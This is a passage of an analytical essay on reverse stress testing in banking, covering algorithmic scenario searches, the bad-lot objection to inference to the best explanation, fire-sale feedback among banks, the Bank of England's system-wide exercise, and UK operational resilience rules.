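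In Baes and Schaanning's model, each bank chooses the sales that cost it least, and an algorithm searches for the initial shocks that make the resulting contagion as bad as possible. Using data from the European Banking Authority's 2016 stress test, they sorted 10,000 worst-case scenarios into 12 families. The scenarios varied widely, but those within a family tended to hit the same banks. Baes and Schaanning call this an "Anna Karenina" principle, by which stressful scenarios differ but all stress the same banks. If that holds more generally, a supervisor does not need to guess the right scenario, because any sufficiently bad one would reveal the weak banks.

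Klaus Düllmann (2019) of the European Central Bank, who discussed an earlier draft at a workshop, highlighted another finding, that the banks that lost most from the initial shock were not the ones that lost most from the fire sales. A bank that tested only its own loans could therefore look safe and still be among the worst hit. Düllmann also questioned the selection of scenarios. Of the 22,500 shocks tried, the draft analysed the 400 with fire-sale losses above €40 billion, without justifying that threshold or showing how plausible the chosen scenarios were. The shocks moved together as they had in the past, but this did not make the scenarios likely. The selection still depended on people's arbitrary choices of limits and thresholds.

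In *From Stress to Strategy*, Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro (2026) gave the banks more freedom. In their model, Canada's six largest banks adjust their loans, securities and funding every quarter, weighing profit against the risk of getting too close to the regulatory minimum. Prices depend on what all six do. The model settles each quarter at a Nash equilibrium, in which no bank could do better by changing only its own choice.

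They generated 10,000 possible paths for the economy, ran the banks through each, and kept those in which at least two banks came within half a percentage point of their minimum capital ratio. After two years, 280 paths qualified:

- In 181 of them, economic growth slowed, as in a conventional stress test.
- In 65, house prices were weak while the economy kept growing.
- In 34, oil prices rose and the Canadian dollar strengthened, again without a slowdown.

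Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro explain the oil paths as "Dutch disease", in which a resource boom strengthens the currency and hurts other exporters, who then struggle to repay their loans. Anyone who starts by imagining a recession, as the FSA did in 2009, would be unlikely to think of a banking crisis that begins with an oil boom. The horizon also mattered, since after one year only one path in 10,000 qualified, and it was a slowdown.

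The model does not represent exporters' debts, so this explanation is theirs rather than a result of the model. The model shows only that bank stress tends to occur alongside expensive oil and a strong currency. The number of such paths also depends on how well the program that generated them represents the Canadian economy.

### Combinations inside the model, mechanisms outside it

The oil boom is probably the best example of a search finding a combination that nobody had examined. Economists already knew about oil prices, exchange rates and bank capital, but a committee would have had little reason to combine them. Searches also do well with moderate shocks that are harmless alone, such as the pair (1.60, 1.46) in the two-shock example, and with losses that reach a bank through other banks, as in the fire sales.

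Computer searches can even turn up results that nobody wrote into the model. When Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro simulated 1,000 scenarios, total lending stayed fairly steady until the weakest bank's capital ratio fell below about 9.5%, then dropped sharply. They had not programmed that threshold, which came from the banks' growing caution near the minimum combined with the effect of their sales on prices. A defender of computer searches can fairly say that the model produced the sudden drop without anyone having to imagine it first.

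But someone had to build the caution and the price effect into the model. A search varies a model's quantities and can find unexpected consequences of its rules, but it does not add quantities or rules. The banks in Grigat and Caccioli's network can only write down loans, so no shock will make them hoard cash as real banks did in 2008. Hipp and Ojea-Ferreiro acknowledge similar gaps. Their model uses quarterly steps, so it cannot show a bank running out of cash in a week, and it leaves out insurers, asset managers and other non-banks whose trades could make matters worse.

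Better data often will not solve this. A missing rule should show up as losses that the model fails to predict, but the two-shock example suggests that these losses can be hard to recognize. In a mild year with shocks of (0.5, 0.5), the interaction term adds £0.25 billion to a loss of £1.5 billion, which an analyst could easily mistake for noise. At (2.5, 2), it adds £5 billion to a loss of £7 billion. Most of the data comes from calm years, when the term is hardest to detect, and the bank may never have been through the conditions in which it does the most damage.

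Someone therefore has to suspect the interaction before it is obvious in the data. The idea might come from a colleague, a critic or a language model, but the search cannot use it until someone writes it as an equation. Critics think this limit applies to any reasoning from a failure back to its causes, with or without a computer.

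## The case that a backward search returns only causes someone has thought of

A search could not use the missing interaction term until someone suspected it. Philosophers have long studied this limit in everyday and scientific reasoning from effects to causes, and some doubt that choosing well among the listed causes is evidence that the list includes the right one.

### Thinking of a cause and choosing one

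Abductive inference is reasoning from an outcome to the explanation that best accounts for it. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed that an undiscovered planet was responsible, and observers soon found Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that philosophers use "abduction" both for thinking of an explanation and for justifying it.

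The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who coined the term, was mainly interested in how people think of explanations. Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea" and gave it roughly this form:

- We observe a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So we have reason to suspect that A is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* recounts a problem that Harry Frankfurt found with Peirce's form in 1958. The explanation A already appears in the second line, so anyone who reasons this way must have thought of it beforehand. The form helps people decide whether an idea deserves attention, but they have to get the idea some other way.

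Most later philosophers have concentrated on choosing among explanations. Gilbert Harman called this "inference to the best explanation" in 1965, and Peter Lipton became its most influential defender. In the textbook version, a person compares several candidate explanations of some evidence and infers that the best one is true, usually judging them by their simplicity, generality and fit with established theories.

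A reverse stress test requires people to think of scenarios in which the bank would be expected to fail, and then to choose among them. The Financial Services Authority's guidance said little about how to think of them, beyond telling firms to gather a wide range of scenarios and to ask board members for ideas. Most of its other instructions were about applying management actions to scenarios already on the list, narrowing the list, ranking what remained and getting approval.

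An imagined failure also gives analysts less evidence than a real one. If Adams and Leverrier had guessed wrongly, the movements of Uranus might have revealed the error and given them a reason to keep looking. A bank that has only imagined its failure has no emails or trading records that could contradict a wrong explanation.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, set out the best-known objection to inference to the best explanation in 1989. The argument has five premises:

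1. People can compare only the explanations that someone has proposed.
2. The comparison shows, at most, that one explanation is better than its actual rivals.
3. To believe an explanation is to consider it more likely to be true than not.
4. The best explanation on a list can be that likely only if the truth is more likely than not to be somewhere on the list.
5. Comparing the explanations with one another does not show that the truth is probably on the list.

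Anyone who believes the winning explanation must therefore also believe that the list probably includes the true one, and comparing the explanations on the list cannot justify that belief. Without it, the winner may be only "the best of a bad lot".

Finnur Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, illustrates this with a person who hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and whose cheese disappears. The person considers an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and the possibility that the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of these explanations, so the person will choose it if they never think of a mouse.

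Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) point out in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the objection would hold even if the best explanation were generally true, because people can choose only from explanations they have thought of.

Even if a reverse stress test produces a good list of scenarios, the top one may not be probable. In one of van Fraassen's examples, one of six horses will probably win a race, and horse No. 1 is the best of them. A sensible person might still decline to predict that it will win, since the favourite in such a race could have a 30% chance.

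Van Fraassen rejected the idea that evolution has given people a talent for thinking of the right explanations, because natural selection favours traits that helped in the past, and those traits may not help with new theories. There is even less reason to expect an inborn talent for foreseeing how a new credit product will fail.

### What scientists failed to think of

The bad lot argument shows that the truth may be missing from a list of explanations, but not how often this happens. The philosopher Kyle Stanford looked for evidence in the history of science. He uses the term "unconceived alternative" for a serious explanation that is missing from the list because nobody has thought of it.

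The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of mechanics, in which scientists moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to today's. At each stage, the evidence they already had also strongly supported the later theories, but nobody had yet thought of those theories, let alone dismissed them. Kyle Stanford argues that the same thing happened repeatedly in virtually every scientific field, and that our best current theories therefore probably also have rivals that nobody has thought of.

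Critics accept much of this history but not the conclusion. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that the history shows, at most, that people are bad at noticing alternatives when they exist, not that alternatives to today's theories probably exist. Philip Kitcher wants to see an actual rival before giving up confidence in a theory. That policy suits scientists, who can change theories when someone finds a rival, but a bank that follows it may learn of a missing cause by failing.

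Kyle Stanford's argument is also weaker for banks than for fundamental physics, because unconceived mechanisms seem to have played little part in the 2008 crisis. But usually only a few people draw up a bank's list of possible causes, so it can omit some that are well known elsewhere. Before the Moerdijk accident, staff at other Shell sites had already seen incidents with the changed catalyst. Asking more people can fix this kind of omission, but it would not have helped Aristotle's followers find Newton's laws, because no one had thought of them yet.

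### The share that belongs to "something else"

In 1970, Abner Shimony represented the missing explanations in probability theory with a catch-all hypothesis, that all the available explanations are false. For a bank, this means that the failure had a cause not on the list. Shimony suggested assigning probabilities to the available explanations but not to the catch-all. Trying different probabilities for the catch-all, though, shows how much the missing causes matter.

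Let c be the probability of the catch-all, given that the bank has failed. The listed causes share the remaining 1 − c. If cause i has a fraction wᵢ of the total for listed causes, then

P(cause i | failure) = wᵢ × (1 − c)

When analysts compare two listed causes, they divide one of these probabilities by the other, and 1 − c cancels out. The ranking is therefore the same for any c below 1.

Suppose a bank lists three causes of failure and estimates how likely each is to make it fail in a given year. To keep the sums simple, each failure has only one cause.

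| Cause | Yearly chance of causing failure | Share of failures if c = 5% | Share of failures if c = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing crash | 0.05% | 47.5% | 20% |
| Default of large borrowers | 0.03% | 28.5% | 12% |
| Rogue trader | 0.02% | 19% | 8% |
| Something else | Unknown | 5% | 60% |

The housing crash ranks first whether c is 5% or 60%, and it is always two and a half times as likely as the rogue trader. But the bank's total yearly chance of failing is 0.10% ÷ (1 − c), which is about 1 in 950 if c is 5% and 1 in 400 if c is 60%. If the board will accept no more than 1 in 800, the bank is safe enough when c is 5%, but its risk is twice the limit when c is 60%.

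The catch-all also limits what analysts can learn by ruling causes out. Suppose the bank actually fails, and investigators clear the borrowers and the traders. If c was 5%, the probability that a housing crash caused the failure rises from 47.5% to about 90%. If c was 60%, it rises only from 20% to 25%, because most of the freed probability goes to "something else". *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives a general limit: if an unconceived explanation is likely to be at least as plausible as the best available one, eliminating every other rival cannot raise the best one's probability above about 50%.

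It is hard to choose a value for c. The catch-all makes no definite predictions, so evidence rarely counts against it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which presents a model for judging whether digital systems are conscious, considers reserving some probability for an unknown theory but rejects the idea because the theory's likelihood and predictions were unknown. For this reason, it warns readers to be cautious about the combined results. Bank supervisors have slightly more evidence, since they could check how many failed banks had listed the eventual cause in their last test, but so few banks fail that the estimate would be rough.

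### How philosophers have replied

Lipton's most interesting reply is that people can rank explanations reliably only if their background beliefs are roughly true, and they formed those beliefs by thinking of earlier explanations and ranking them. Anyone who grants that people rank well should therefore grant that they are also good at thinking of true explanations. This argument has some force, because a risk team that can tell a serious scenario from a silly one must know a good deal about how banks fail, and that knowledge should help it think of scenarios.

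Dellsén answers that "ranking reliably" could mean putting the explanation with more evidence first, or putting the one closer to the truth first. People can do the first even if their background beliefs are badly wrong, but nobody can do the second when the evidence is misleading. Until the 1950s or 1960s, geologists had better evidence for fixed continents than for Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, so they ranked the theories correctly by their evidence but got the wrong answer. A bank that judged recessions by the calm 25 years before 2007 could also have followed its evidence correctly and been wrong.

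Lipton also suggested comparing an explanation with its own negation, since the two together cover every possibility. Dellsén tests this on a house with a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. A burglary explains all of these and the absence of a burglary explains none of them, so burglary is easily the better explanation. But any other explanation would also do better than its own negation. A bank can likewise complete its list of scenarios by adding "none of the above", but this doesn't help, because nobody can work out what "none of the above" would do to the bank's capital.

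Jonah Schupbach considers the objection misguided because any form of reasoning can give false conclusions if people put bad material into it, and the fault then lies in the material rather than the form. Dellsén replies that the premises in the cheese example are all true. The person did hear scratching, and the prank was the best of the explanations considered, yet the conclusion is improbable, which never happens when a valid deductive argument has true premises.

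Even if Schupbach is right, the defence does little to support reverse stress testing. It would show that the method of choosing among scenarios is not at fault, but the bank would still be responsible for the quality of its list of scenarios, which is where the rules offer the least guidance.

Other philosophers have tried to repair the textbook rule. Alan Musgrave and Lipton would accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough, but nobody has produced a workable standard for "good enough". Theo Kuipers concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than the other candidates, which suits a ranking of scenarios but gives no assurance about the total risk. *There Are No Bad Lots* (Davey 2024) would let people draw an inference only once they had particular justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. A bank that followed this rule would spend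 longer gathering scenarios before it narrowed them down. It would probably catch the overlooked mouse, but the rule would not require it to find a mechanism that nobody has conceived, since that is hardly an easily available explanation.

### When an unsuccessful search counts as evidence

If a bank searches hard for another cause and finds none, that is some evidence that its list is complete. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, a reply to Kyle Stanford about scientific theories, Dellsén calculates how strong this kind of evidence is. The same calculation applies to a list of causes.

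Let a be the probability, before the search, that the list is complete, and let s be the probability that the search would find a missing cause if there were one. If the list is complete, the search is certain to find nothing. If it is incomplete, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − s. By Bayes' theorem,

P(list complete | nothing found) = a ÷ (a + (1 − s)(1 − a))

In Dellsén's example, the probability that no alternative is missing (a) starts at only 20%, and a search would find a missing one 90% of the time (s). An unsuccessful search raises that probability to about 71%. If a bank instead holds a short workshop that would find a missing cause only 30% of the time, an unsuccessful workshop raises the probability from 20% to just 26%.

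Everything therefore depends on s. Dellsén gives four signs that it is high for a scientific theory: people find the subject easy to think about, researchers are open to alternatives, many skilled people have worked on it, and they have had a long time to do so. A typical bank does poorly on several of these. Its risk team is small compared with a scientific field. The banker in Haldane's story thought staff had no incentive to show management a severe scenario, which is a strong form of closed-mindedness. Time is shortest for new products, where the Basel Committee expected reverse tests to help most. Those tests may well be worthwhile, but the bank should put little trust in a short list of causes for a product that has existed for two years.

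### Whether anyone can list everything

Kyle Stanford's argument about incomplete lists exempts cases where people can state all the possibilities clearly. A bank or a chemical plant might seem to qualify, since its owners have a record of everything in it. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* doubts that people can recognise such cases. The scientists in Stanford's examples were reasonably sure they had considered all the plausible alternatives.

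Some lists are complete only because they are vague. A bank's capital is its assets minus its debts, so it can fall only if the assets fall or the debts rise. That list is complete, but "the assets fall" is too vague to prepare for. Similarly, researchers studying human origins could once divide the possibilities by whether humans evolved in Africa, elsewhere or both. Genetic data then led them to a range of theories about how much different populations had interbred, and the old division no longer helped them choose among those theories.

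More detailed lists have trouble covering interactions. If a plant has ten valves, each open or closed, an engineer can list all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of positions. But if each valve has a controller that opens or closes it depending on the other nine, the controller's rule must specify a response to each of the 512 combinations of those nine. There are therefore 2⁵¹² possible rules for a single controller, a number with 155 digits.

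The designers of an engineered system chose its rules and wrote them down, so the engineer does not need to list them. A complete list of causes is therefore more plausible for an engineered system than for a bank, where depositors and traders follow no written rules and can change their minds. The Financial Services Authority defined failure as a loss of market confidence, and a bank's accounts do not list the reasons people might stop trusting it.

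Even in a plant, the list covers only interactions people know about. An inventory at Moerdijk would have included the ethylbenzene and the catalyst, but not the reaction between them.

Backward searches can find combinations of events that nobody had listed, as the fault tree and the model of Canadian banks both did. People have to think only of the events and how they affect one another. The objection that these searches return only failures someone has already imagined therefore holds mainly for failures whose mechanism nobody has thought of.

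### Acting on a cause without believing it

Scientists usually want the true explanation, but someone running a reverse stress test needs only a cause that is likely and harmful enough to justify a remedy. Several causes may meet that standard.

Van Fraassen's argument leaves room for this because it concerns belief rather than action. In one of his examples, borrowed from William James, a walker in the mountains must either jump a crevasse or spend the night in the cold. Both a fall and a night outside would almost certainly be fatal. The walker is right to jump, even if the chance of getting across is very low. Dellsén similarly thinks that inference to the best explanation mainly helps people choose working hypotheses to investigate further, and for that purpose they can do no better than the best explanation they have.

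If the hypothetical bank protects itself completely against a housing crash, it cuts its yearly chance of failing by 0.05 percentage points. The benefit is the same whether the catch-all is 5% or 60%, so the bank can decide whether the protection is worth its cost without knowing what is missing from the list.

The bank does need to know how large the catch-all is before it declares itself safe. Removing all three listed causes would lower its yearly chance of failing to about 1 in 19,000 if the catch-all had been 5%, but only to about 1 in 670 if it had been 60%, which is still above the board's limit of 1 in 800.

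## The case that one firm cannot find a failure made by many firms' reactions

Even a bank with a complete list of possible causes of failure could misjudge its danger, because its losses depend partly on what other firms do in the same crisis. It can see its own positions and plans but not theirs. Some economists and supervisors therefore think a firm's search is limited more by missing information about other firms than by a lack of imagination.

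Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues made this argument in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), soon after the 2008 crisis. Regulators had assumed that making each bank safe would make the financial system safe, which the five economists called a "fallacy of composition". It is prudent for one bank to sell an asset that has become riskier, but if many banks do so, they set off a fire sale. Part of the risk therefore comes from the banks' own responses, and this part is greater when they all react to the same thing, such as current market prices.

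### What a firm's test holds fixed

A firm makes the fixed-reaction assumption when it tests itself as if other firms would not change their behaviour in response to the same stress. This assumption can affect several parts of the test.

Analysts usually choose a fall in asset prices as part of the scenario and then calculate the firm's losses, so the fall stays the same however much other firms sell. They may also treat funding as fixed by assuming that the firm can replace loans as they fall due, perhaps at a higher cost. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reported that before 2008, banks' tests missed the scale and length of the disruption to lending between banks.

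A test may also treat each trading partner as either sound or bankrupt. But a sound partner worried about its own position can demand more collateral, lend only for shorter periods or refuse to make new loans.

The assumption probably harms a reverse test most in how the test treats management actions. The firm has to exclude any scenario it would survive by acting, but its actions may work much less well when other firms are taking them too. In its eleventh principle, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision told banks to check their protective measures for times when "multiple institutions simultaneously could be pursuing similar risk mitigating strategies".

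### Ten banks and one asset

In this example, ten copies of the hypothetical bank each hold £50 billion of the same bond. Each bank breaches its hurdle rate if it loses more than £4 billion, and each plans to sell £10 billion of the bond if depositors start withdrawing money. The bond's price falls by 0.1% for every £1 billion sold, whoever sells it. For simplicity, all sales take place at the final price.

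Each bank works out what its own sale would do:

10 × 0.1% = 1%

A 1% fall on £50 billion costs the bank £0.5 billion. It survives easily, so it excludes the scenario from its reverse test.

Then depositors become nervous about all ten banks at once, and every bank carries out its plan:

10 × 10 × 0.1% = 10%

Each bank now loses £5 billion and breaches its hurdle rate. It also raises only £9 billion from the sale, instead of the £9.9 billion it had counted on. To raise the full amount, each bank would have to sell about £11.1 billion, which would push the price down by 11.1% and increase each bank's loss to about £5.6 billion.

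In general, if bank i sells an amount qᵢ and each unit sold lowers the price by a fraction λ, the bank's own test gives a fall of λqᵢ. The actual fall is

λ(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

The bank knows qᵢ and can estimate λ, but the other amounts are in other banks' plans. Even if all ten banks employed excellent analysts and checked every sum, each would still conclude that it was safe. A more powerful computer would not help, because it would be searching the same records.

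By searching backward, each bank can work out that a price fall of more than 8% would ruin it, since £4 billion is 8% of £50 billion. It then has to judge how likely such a fall is. Its own sale accounts for only one percentage point of the fall, and if the bond has never fallen that far, the bank may rank the scenario as remote. The bank would then have found the loss that would ruin it, but not the fairly ordinary event, a spell of nervous depositors, that would cause that loss.

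Every banker in this example knows that heavy selling lowers prices, but the banks underestimate the size of the effect by a factor of ten. Van Fraassen's objection, that the true explanation may be missing from the list, therefore does not describe their mistake, and a longer list of causes would not correct it.

### How large the error might be

Real banks are not identical, so the error will usually be smaller than tenfold. Haldane used share prices to make a rough estimate for large UK banks. He estimated the loss that each bank should exceed only 10% of the time, first without any condition on other banks and then assuming that they were also under stress. Assuming stress at other banks raised the median estimate by about 40% and almost doubled the estimate for some banks. But banks' shares also fall together when investors fear a recession, so the banks' reactions to one another probably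 explain only part of the increase.

Shared exposure to a shock may even matter more than reactions. *Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) describes a model of Austria's banks that Elsinger and colleagues built in 2006. When several banks failed together in that model, it was mainly because the same conditions had hurt them all, and much less because defaults had spread through loans between banks. If this is typical, a bank could detect most of the danger by testing itself against a bad enough recession, without predicting anyone's behaviour. But the finding concerns defaults on interbank loans, whereas the ten banks harm one another by selling before any of them has defaulted.

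### What supervisors asked firms to do

In the eighth of its 2009 principles, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision told banks to "aim to take into account system-wide interactions and feedback effects". It acknowledged that these effects are rare and so mostly absent from the data banks use every day, and suggested that experts fill the gap with their judgement over repeated rounds of analysis. It did not explain how one bank's experts would learn what other banks intended to do.

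Later practice was mixed. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory and bank stress testing* (2017) reports 2016 surveys of 54 banks and 31 authorities. Two-thirds of the banks ran reverse stress tests, and nearly half ran tests that included feedback effects. The report's example was feedback between funding and credit risk, in which loan losses make lenders wary and higher funding costs then weaken the bank further. A bank can model this on its own balance sheet, so the figure does not show that nearly half of the banks modelled their competitors. Fewer than half of the authorities gave banks guidance on modelling feedback.

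Haldane doubted that banks could do this alone. A bank would have needed a map of the whole financial network to understand the effects of the investment bank Lehman Brothers' failure. He called this "unrealistic even for the authorities, much less an individual firm", but thought the authorities should try to supply the missing information, because no single firm could.

### Assuming a crowded exit

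A firm can reply that it does not need other firms' plans, because it can assume that everyone will sell at the same time. Any of the ten banks could ask how many others would have to sell alongside it before it failed. A fall of more than 8% would make it fail, and that requires total sales of more than £80 billion. The bank itself sells £10 billion, so it fails if at least eight others do the same. This is a small reverse stress test, and it needs no information about the other banks.

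The reply is sound but limited. A bank that has done this calculation knows that its plan depends on other banks staying out of the market, and it can hold more cash or plan to sell several different assets.

But the bank still has to decide whether eight other sellers is realistic. If only two other banks hold the bond, it is giving up profit that its competitors keep, to guard against something that cannot happen. If 15 hold it, even a worst case with nine other sellers is too mild. Supervisors who compared banks' submissions in 2026 found that the banks' planned actions overlapped, but each bank sees only its own submission.

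The price effect is uncertain too. A bank will probably estimate λ from ordinary days, when other banks were willing to buy. In a crisis, some of those banks may be selling instead, and each £1 billion sold could then lower the price by much more than 0.1%. A bank that expects nine others to sell also has a reason to sell early, because the first seller gets the best price, and its sale could trigger theirs.

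### The view from the centre

An authority can collect every firm's positions, which removes one obstacle, but it can still assume that firms' reactions are fixed. Borio and colleagues quote an August 2008 assessment of Iceland in which the International Monetary Fund reported that stress tests suggested the banking system was resilient. The country's largest banks collapsed less than two months later.

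They explain that most system-wide tests calculated only the direct losses from a shock, and that the more sophisticated ones included feedback only in part. They conclude that such tests were poor at giving early warning in calm times, though useful for managing a crisis that had already begun.

One way to improve on this is to ask firms how they would react and compare their answers. The Bank of England did this in its first system-wide exploratory scenario, launched in 2023 after the rush for cash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the 2022 crisis in gilts (UK government bonds). It published the final report in November 2024 (Bank of England, 2024).

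### What about 50 firms expected of one another

The participants included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. All received the same hypothetical shock, in which political tensions disrupted world markets for ten working days. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaulted.

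In the first round, the firms described what they would do, and the staff compared their answers to find where one firm was relying on something another did not intend to do. In the second round, the staff discussed these mismatches with the firms, made market conditions worse to reflect the firms' combined actions, and asked whether they would change their plans.

The clearest mismatch concerned repo, in which a borrower sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back later, in effect taking a short-term loan. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo as a way to meet at least some urgent cash needs. But for over a third of these managers, every bank in the exercise would have refused extra repo to at least one of their funds. Banks were willing to renew existing repo for almost all the clients in the exercise, but would have lent more to fewer than 20% of them.

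The banks had money to lend but refused mainly because they worried about which clients might fail, a sensible precaution for each bank. A fund could not have discovered this from its own accounts. The refusals did little damage in this scenario because funds wanted only modest amounts of extra repo and could usually use cash instead. The Bank of England warned that if funds had held smaller reserves, those surprised by a refusal might have had to sell assets quickly.

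Firms also misjudged the clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect a deposit, called initial margin, in case one of them defaults. The banks and other firms that deal directly with clearing houses overestimated how much extra margin the clearing houses planned to ask for, and the median estimate was nine times too high. Many firms had extrapolated from earlier crises, such as early 2020, when total initial margin rose by 40% worldwide. But the clearing houses' models already accounted for those crises, so initial margin rose by less than 5% in the exercise.

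That error made firms more cautious than they needed to be. After a long calm period, the same method could give estimates that are too low. So a firm cannot correct for its ignorance of other firms just by adding a margin of safety, because it does not know how large the margin should be.

The market for sterling corporate bonds came closest to the ten-bank example. Pension schemes, insurers, investment funds and some banks wanted to sell within days. Banks that trade these bonds were willing to buy about £4 billion of them, with five banks accounting for 85%. Sell orders worth about £3 billion had no buyer. In the second round, after prices had fallen further, orders worth about £2 billion still had no buyer.

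Many of the sales came from pension schemes that needed to top up their liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowing or derivatives to match a scheme's assets to the pensions it has promised. The schemes had agreed beforehand which assets to sell, many had chosen similar ones, and fund managers reported having very little freedom to depart from the plan. In *The SWES*, a speech on the results, Foulger (2024) concluded more generally that behaviour that is rational for each participant can combine to create risks that studying one sector would not reveal.

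However, the selling did not spiral. The Bank of England found no evidence that lower corporate bond prices would force firms into large further sales, and it expected buyers to return over the following weeks and months. The gilt market also coped, though not by a wide margin.

Firms also often predicted one another's reactions correctly. They agreed about the payments that follow directly from a change in market prices, and LDI managers generally knew how pension schemes would respond when a contract specified the response. A firm's position seems to matter less when other firms' reactions follow simple rules that it can read. Expectations diverged most seriously over repo, which depended on each bank's private judgement of each client.

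This evidence rests on what firms said they would do, and they might act differently with real money at stake. The exercise was also a forward test, since officials chose the shock. It is good evidence that firms misjudge one another, but it does not show that an authority could start from a system-wide failure and work back to its causes.

The answers also go out of date. The exercise used firms' positions from October 2023, when hedge funds as a group lent more cash in the gilt repo market than they borrowed. By November 2024 they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank of England estimated that if banks cut this lending by 10% during a similar shock, hedge funds might sell up to £5 billion of gilts, more than doubling the sales in the exercise.

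Publishing the results gives other firms some of the information they lacked. A fund that did not take part has good reason to doubt that it could get extra repo in a crisis. But the published figures are totals, so the fund cannot tell whether its own banks would refuse. It can still arrange to borrow from several banks or keep more cash, and the cash will be useful whatever makes the banks refuse.

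## The case for fixing the outcome and leaving the cause open

UK regulators apply the reasoning behind a fund's spare cash to financial firms' services. They tell each firm to assume that a service will stop, decide how long it could be down before causing serious harm, and prepare to restore it within that time. The firm can do much of this before anyone has listed the possible causes.

PYMNTS's *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience* quotes an example from Sasha Mills of the Bank of England. The head of a payments firm phones early one morning to say its critical systems are down. The cause might be a cyber attack, storm damage to a data centre or a botched IT change. Nobody at the firm knows yet, but customers across the country are already affected.

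### The UK rules, applied to retail payments

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) explains its version of the rules in supervisory statement SS1/21. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and behave in markets, published its version in *Building operational resilience* (PS21/3, 2021). Both versions took effect on 31 March 2022. By then, firms had to identify their important services and set a limit on the disruption of each. They had until 31 March 2025 to make sure they could stay within those limits.

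The hypothetical bank could apply the rules to its retail payments, such as wages, rent and bills, in four steps.

1. **Identify the service.** For the PRA, an important business service is one that a firm provides to people outside it, and whose disruption could threaten the firm's safety or the country's financial stability. The FCA adds services whose loss could cause customers intolerable harm. Retail payments qualify. The bank's human resources department does not.
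2. **Set an impact tolerance.** This is the maximum disruption the bank will treat as tolerable, whatever the cause. The bank imagines payments stopping for an hour, then a day, then two days, until it reaches the point where any more would be dangerous. The limit must include a length of time and must hold on busy days too. The PRA tells firms to ignore both the cause of the disruption and its probability.
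3. **Map the resources.** The bank lists the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service needs, including those that suppliers provide. For payments, these might include a login system, two data centres, a fraud team, customers' payee details and the central system that connects banks.
4. **Test recovery.** The bank takes resources away, on paper or in a live exercise, and checks whether it can restore payments within its tolerance. The test does not examine how the bank might have prevented the disruption.

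The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the whole financial system, has set its own tolerance for payments, which is that they should arrive by the end of the day they are due. Suppose a bank adopts this limit and its payments stop at 9 a.m., leaving 15 hours until midnight.

The bank has much less than 15 hours to restore the service, because it must also work through the payments that pile up. If customers submit 100,000 payments an hour and the system can process 150,000, a six-hour outage leaves a queue of 600,000. New payments keep coming, so the queue shrinks by only 50,000 an hour, and 150,000 payments are still waiting at midnight. If a payments arrive each hour, the system can process c, and D hours remain until the deadline, the longest outage the bank can afford is

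D × (1 − a ÷ c)

which here is 15 × (1 − 2/3), or five hours. The FCA makes the same point without the algebra when it tells firms to set their recovery targets well inside their tolerances.

The bank can also prepare a fallback, such as sending payments through another system. If that system can handle only 30,000 payments an hour, the bank needs to know in advance which ones matter most.

### Resources in place of causes

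Like a reverse stress test, this exercise starts from a bad outcome, but the firm then tests its recovery instead of searching for causes. The European Central Bank did something similar with 109 banks in 2024. Its test assumed that every preventive measure had failed and that an attack had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems, according to Finextra's *ECB cyber security test reveals room for improvement*.

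The approach works because many causes have the same effect. A flood, a fire, a cyber attack and a faulty update can all put a data centre out of action, and the bank then needs another data centre. The bank can therefore replace an open-ended list of causes with a list of resources, which it can compile largely from its own records. Ten resources can be missing in 1,023 combinations, few enough for a computer to check all of them. Even a cause that nobody has thought of may do limited harm if it works by stopping a resource on the list.

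This answers the objection that people can search only among causes they have thought of, but it applies only to interrupted services, and a bank can fail while all its services are running. When the ten banks sold the same bond, their payment systems could have worked perfectly while the falling price ruined the banks. A solvent bank can also lose a service. Duncan Mackinnon and Nathanaël Benjamin of the Bank of England point out in a letter to firms, *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025), that capital absorbs losses but does not repair a disrupted service.

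### What firms did with the rules

The FCA's *Operational resilience*, a set of observations published in May 2024, ten months before the 2025 deadline, described uneven preparations. Most tolerances set only a length of time, with no limit on, say, the number or value of delayed payments. Firms often gave little reason for the limits they had chosen. They had also done little to test response plans, the temporary measures that give a firm more time to restore the main service.

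The FCA's *Operational resilience* (March 2026) reported good progress. Firms had invested in protected copies of their data and standby data centres, and some had run tests jointly with their suppliers. But the FCA recognised that many firms would still struggle to stay within their tolerances after a severe cyber attack or a major supplier outage.

The list of resources also had gaps. According to Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of the same review, some firms still concentrated on IT when they mapped their services and missed other dependencies, particularly on third parties. Some firms also said they could recover from any scenario, without evidence that they had tested this enough. The FCA questioned how their boards could have had enough assurance to approve that statement. The FCA based its findings on firms' own assessments and did not say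 how many firms had each problem.

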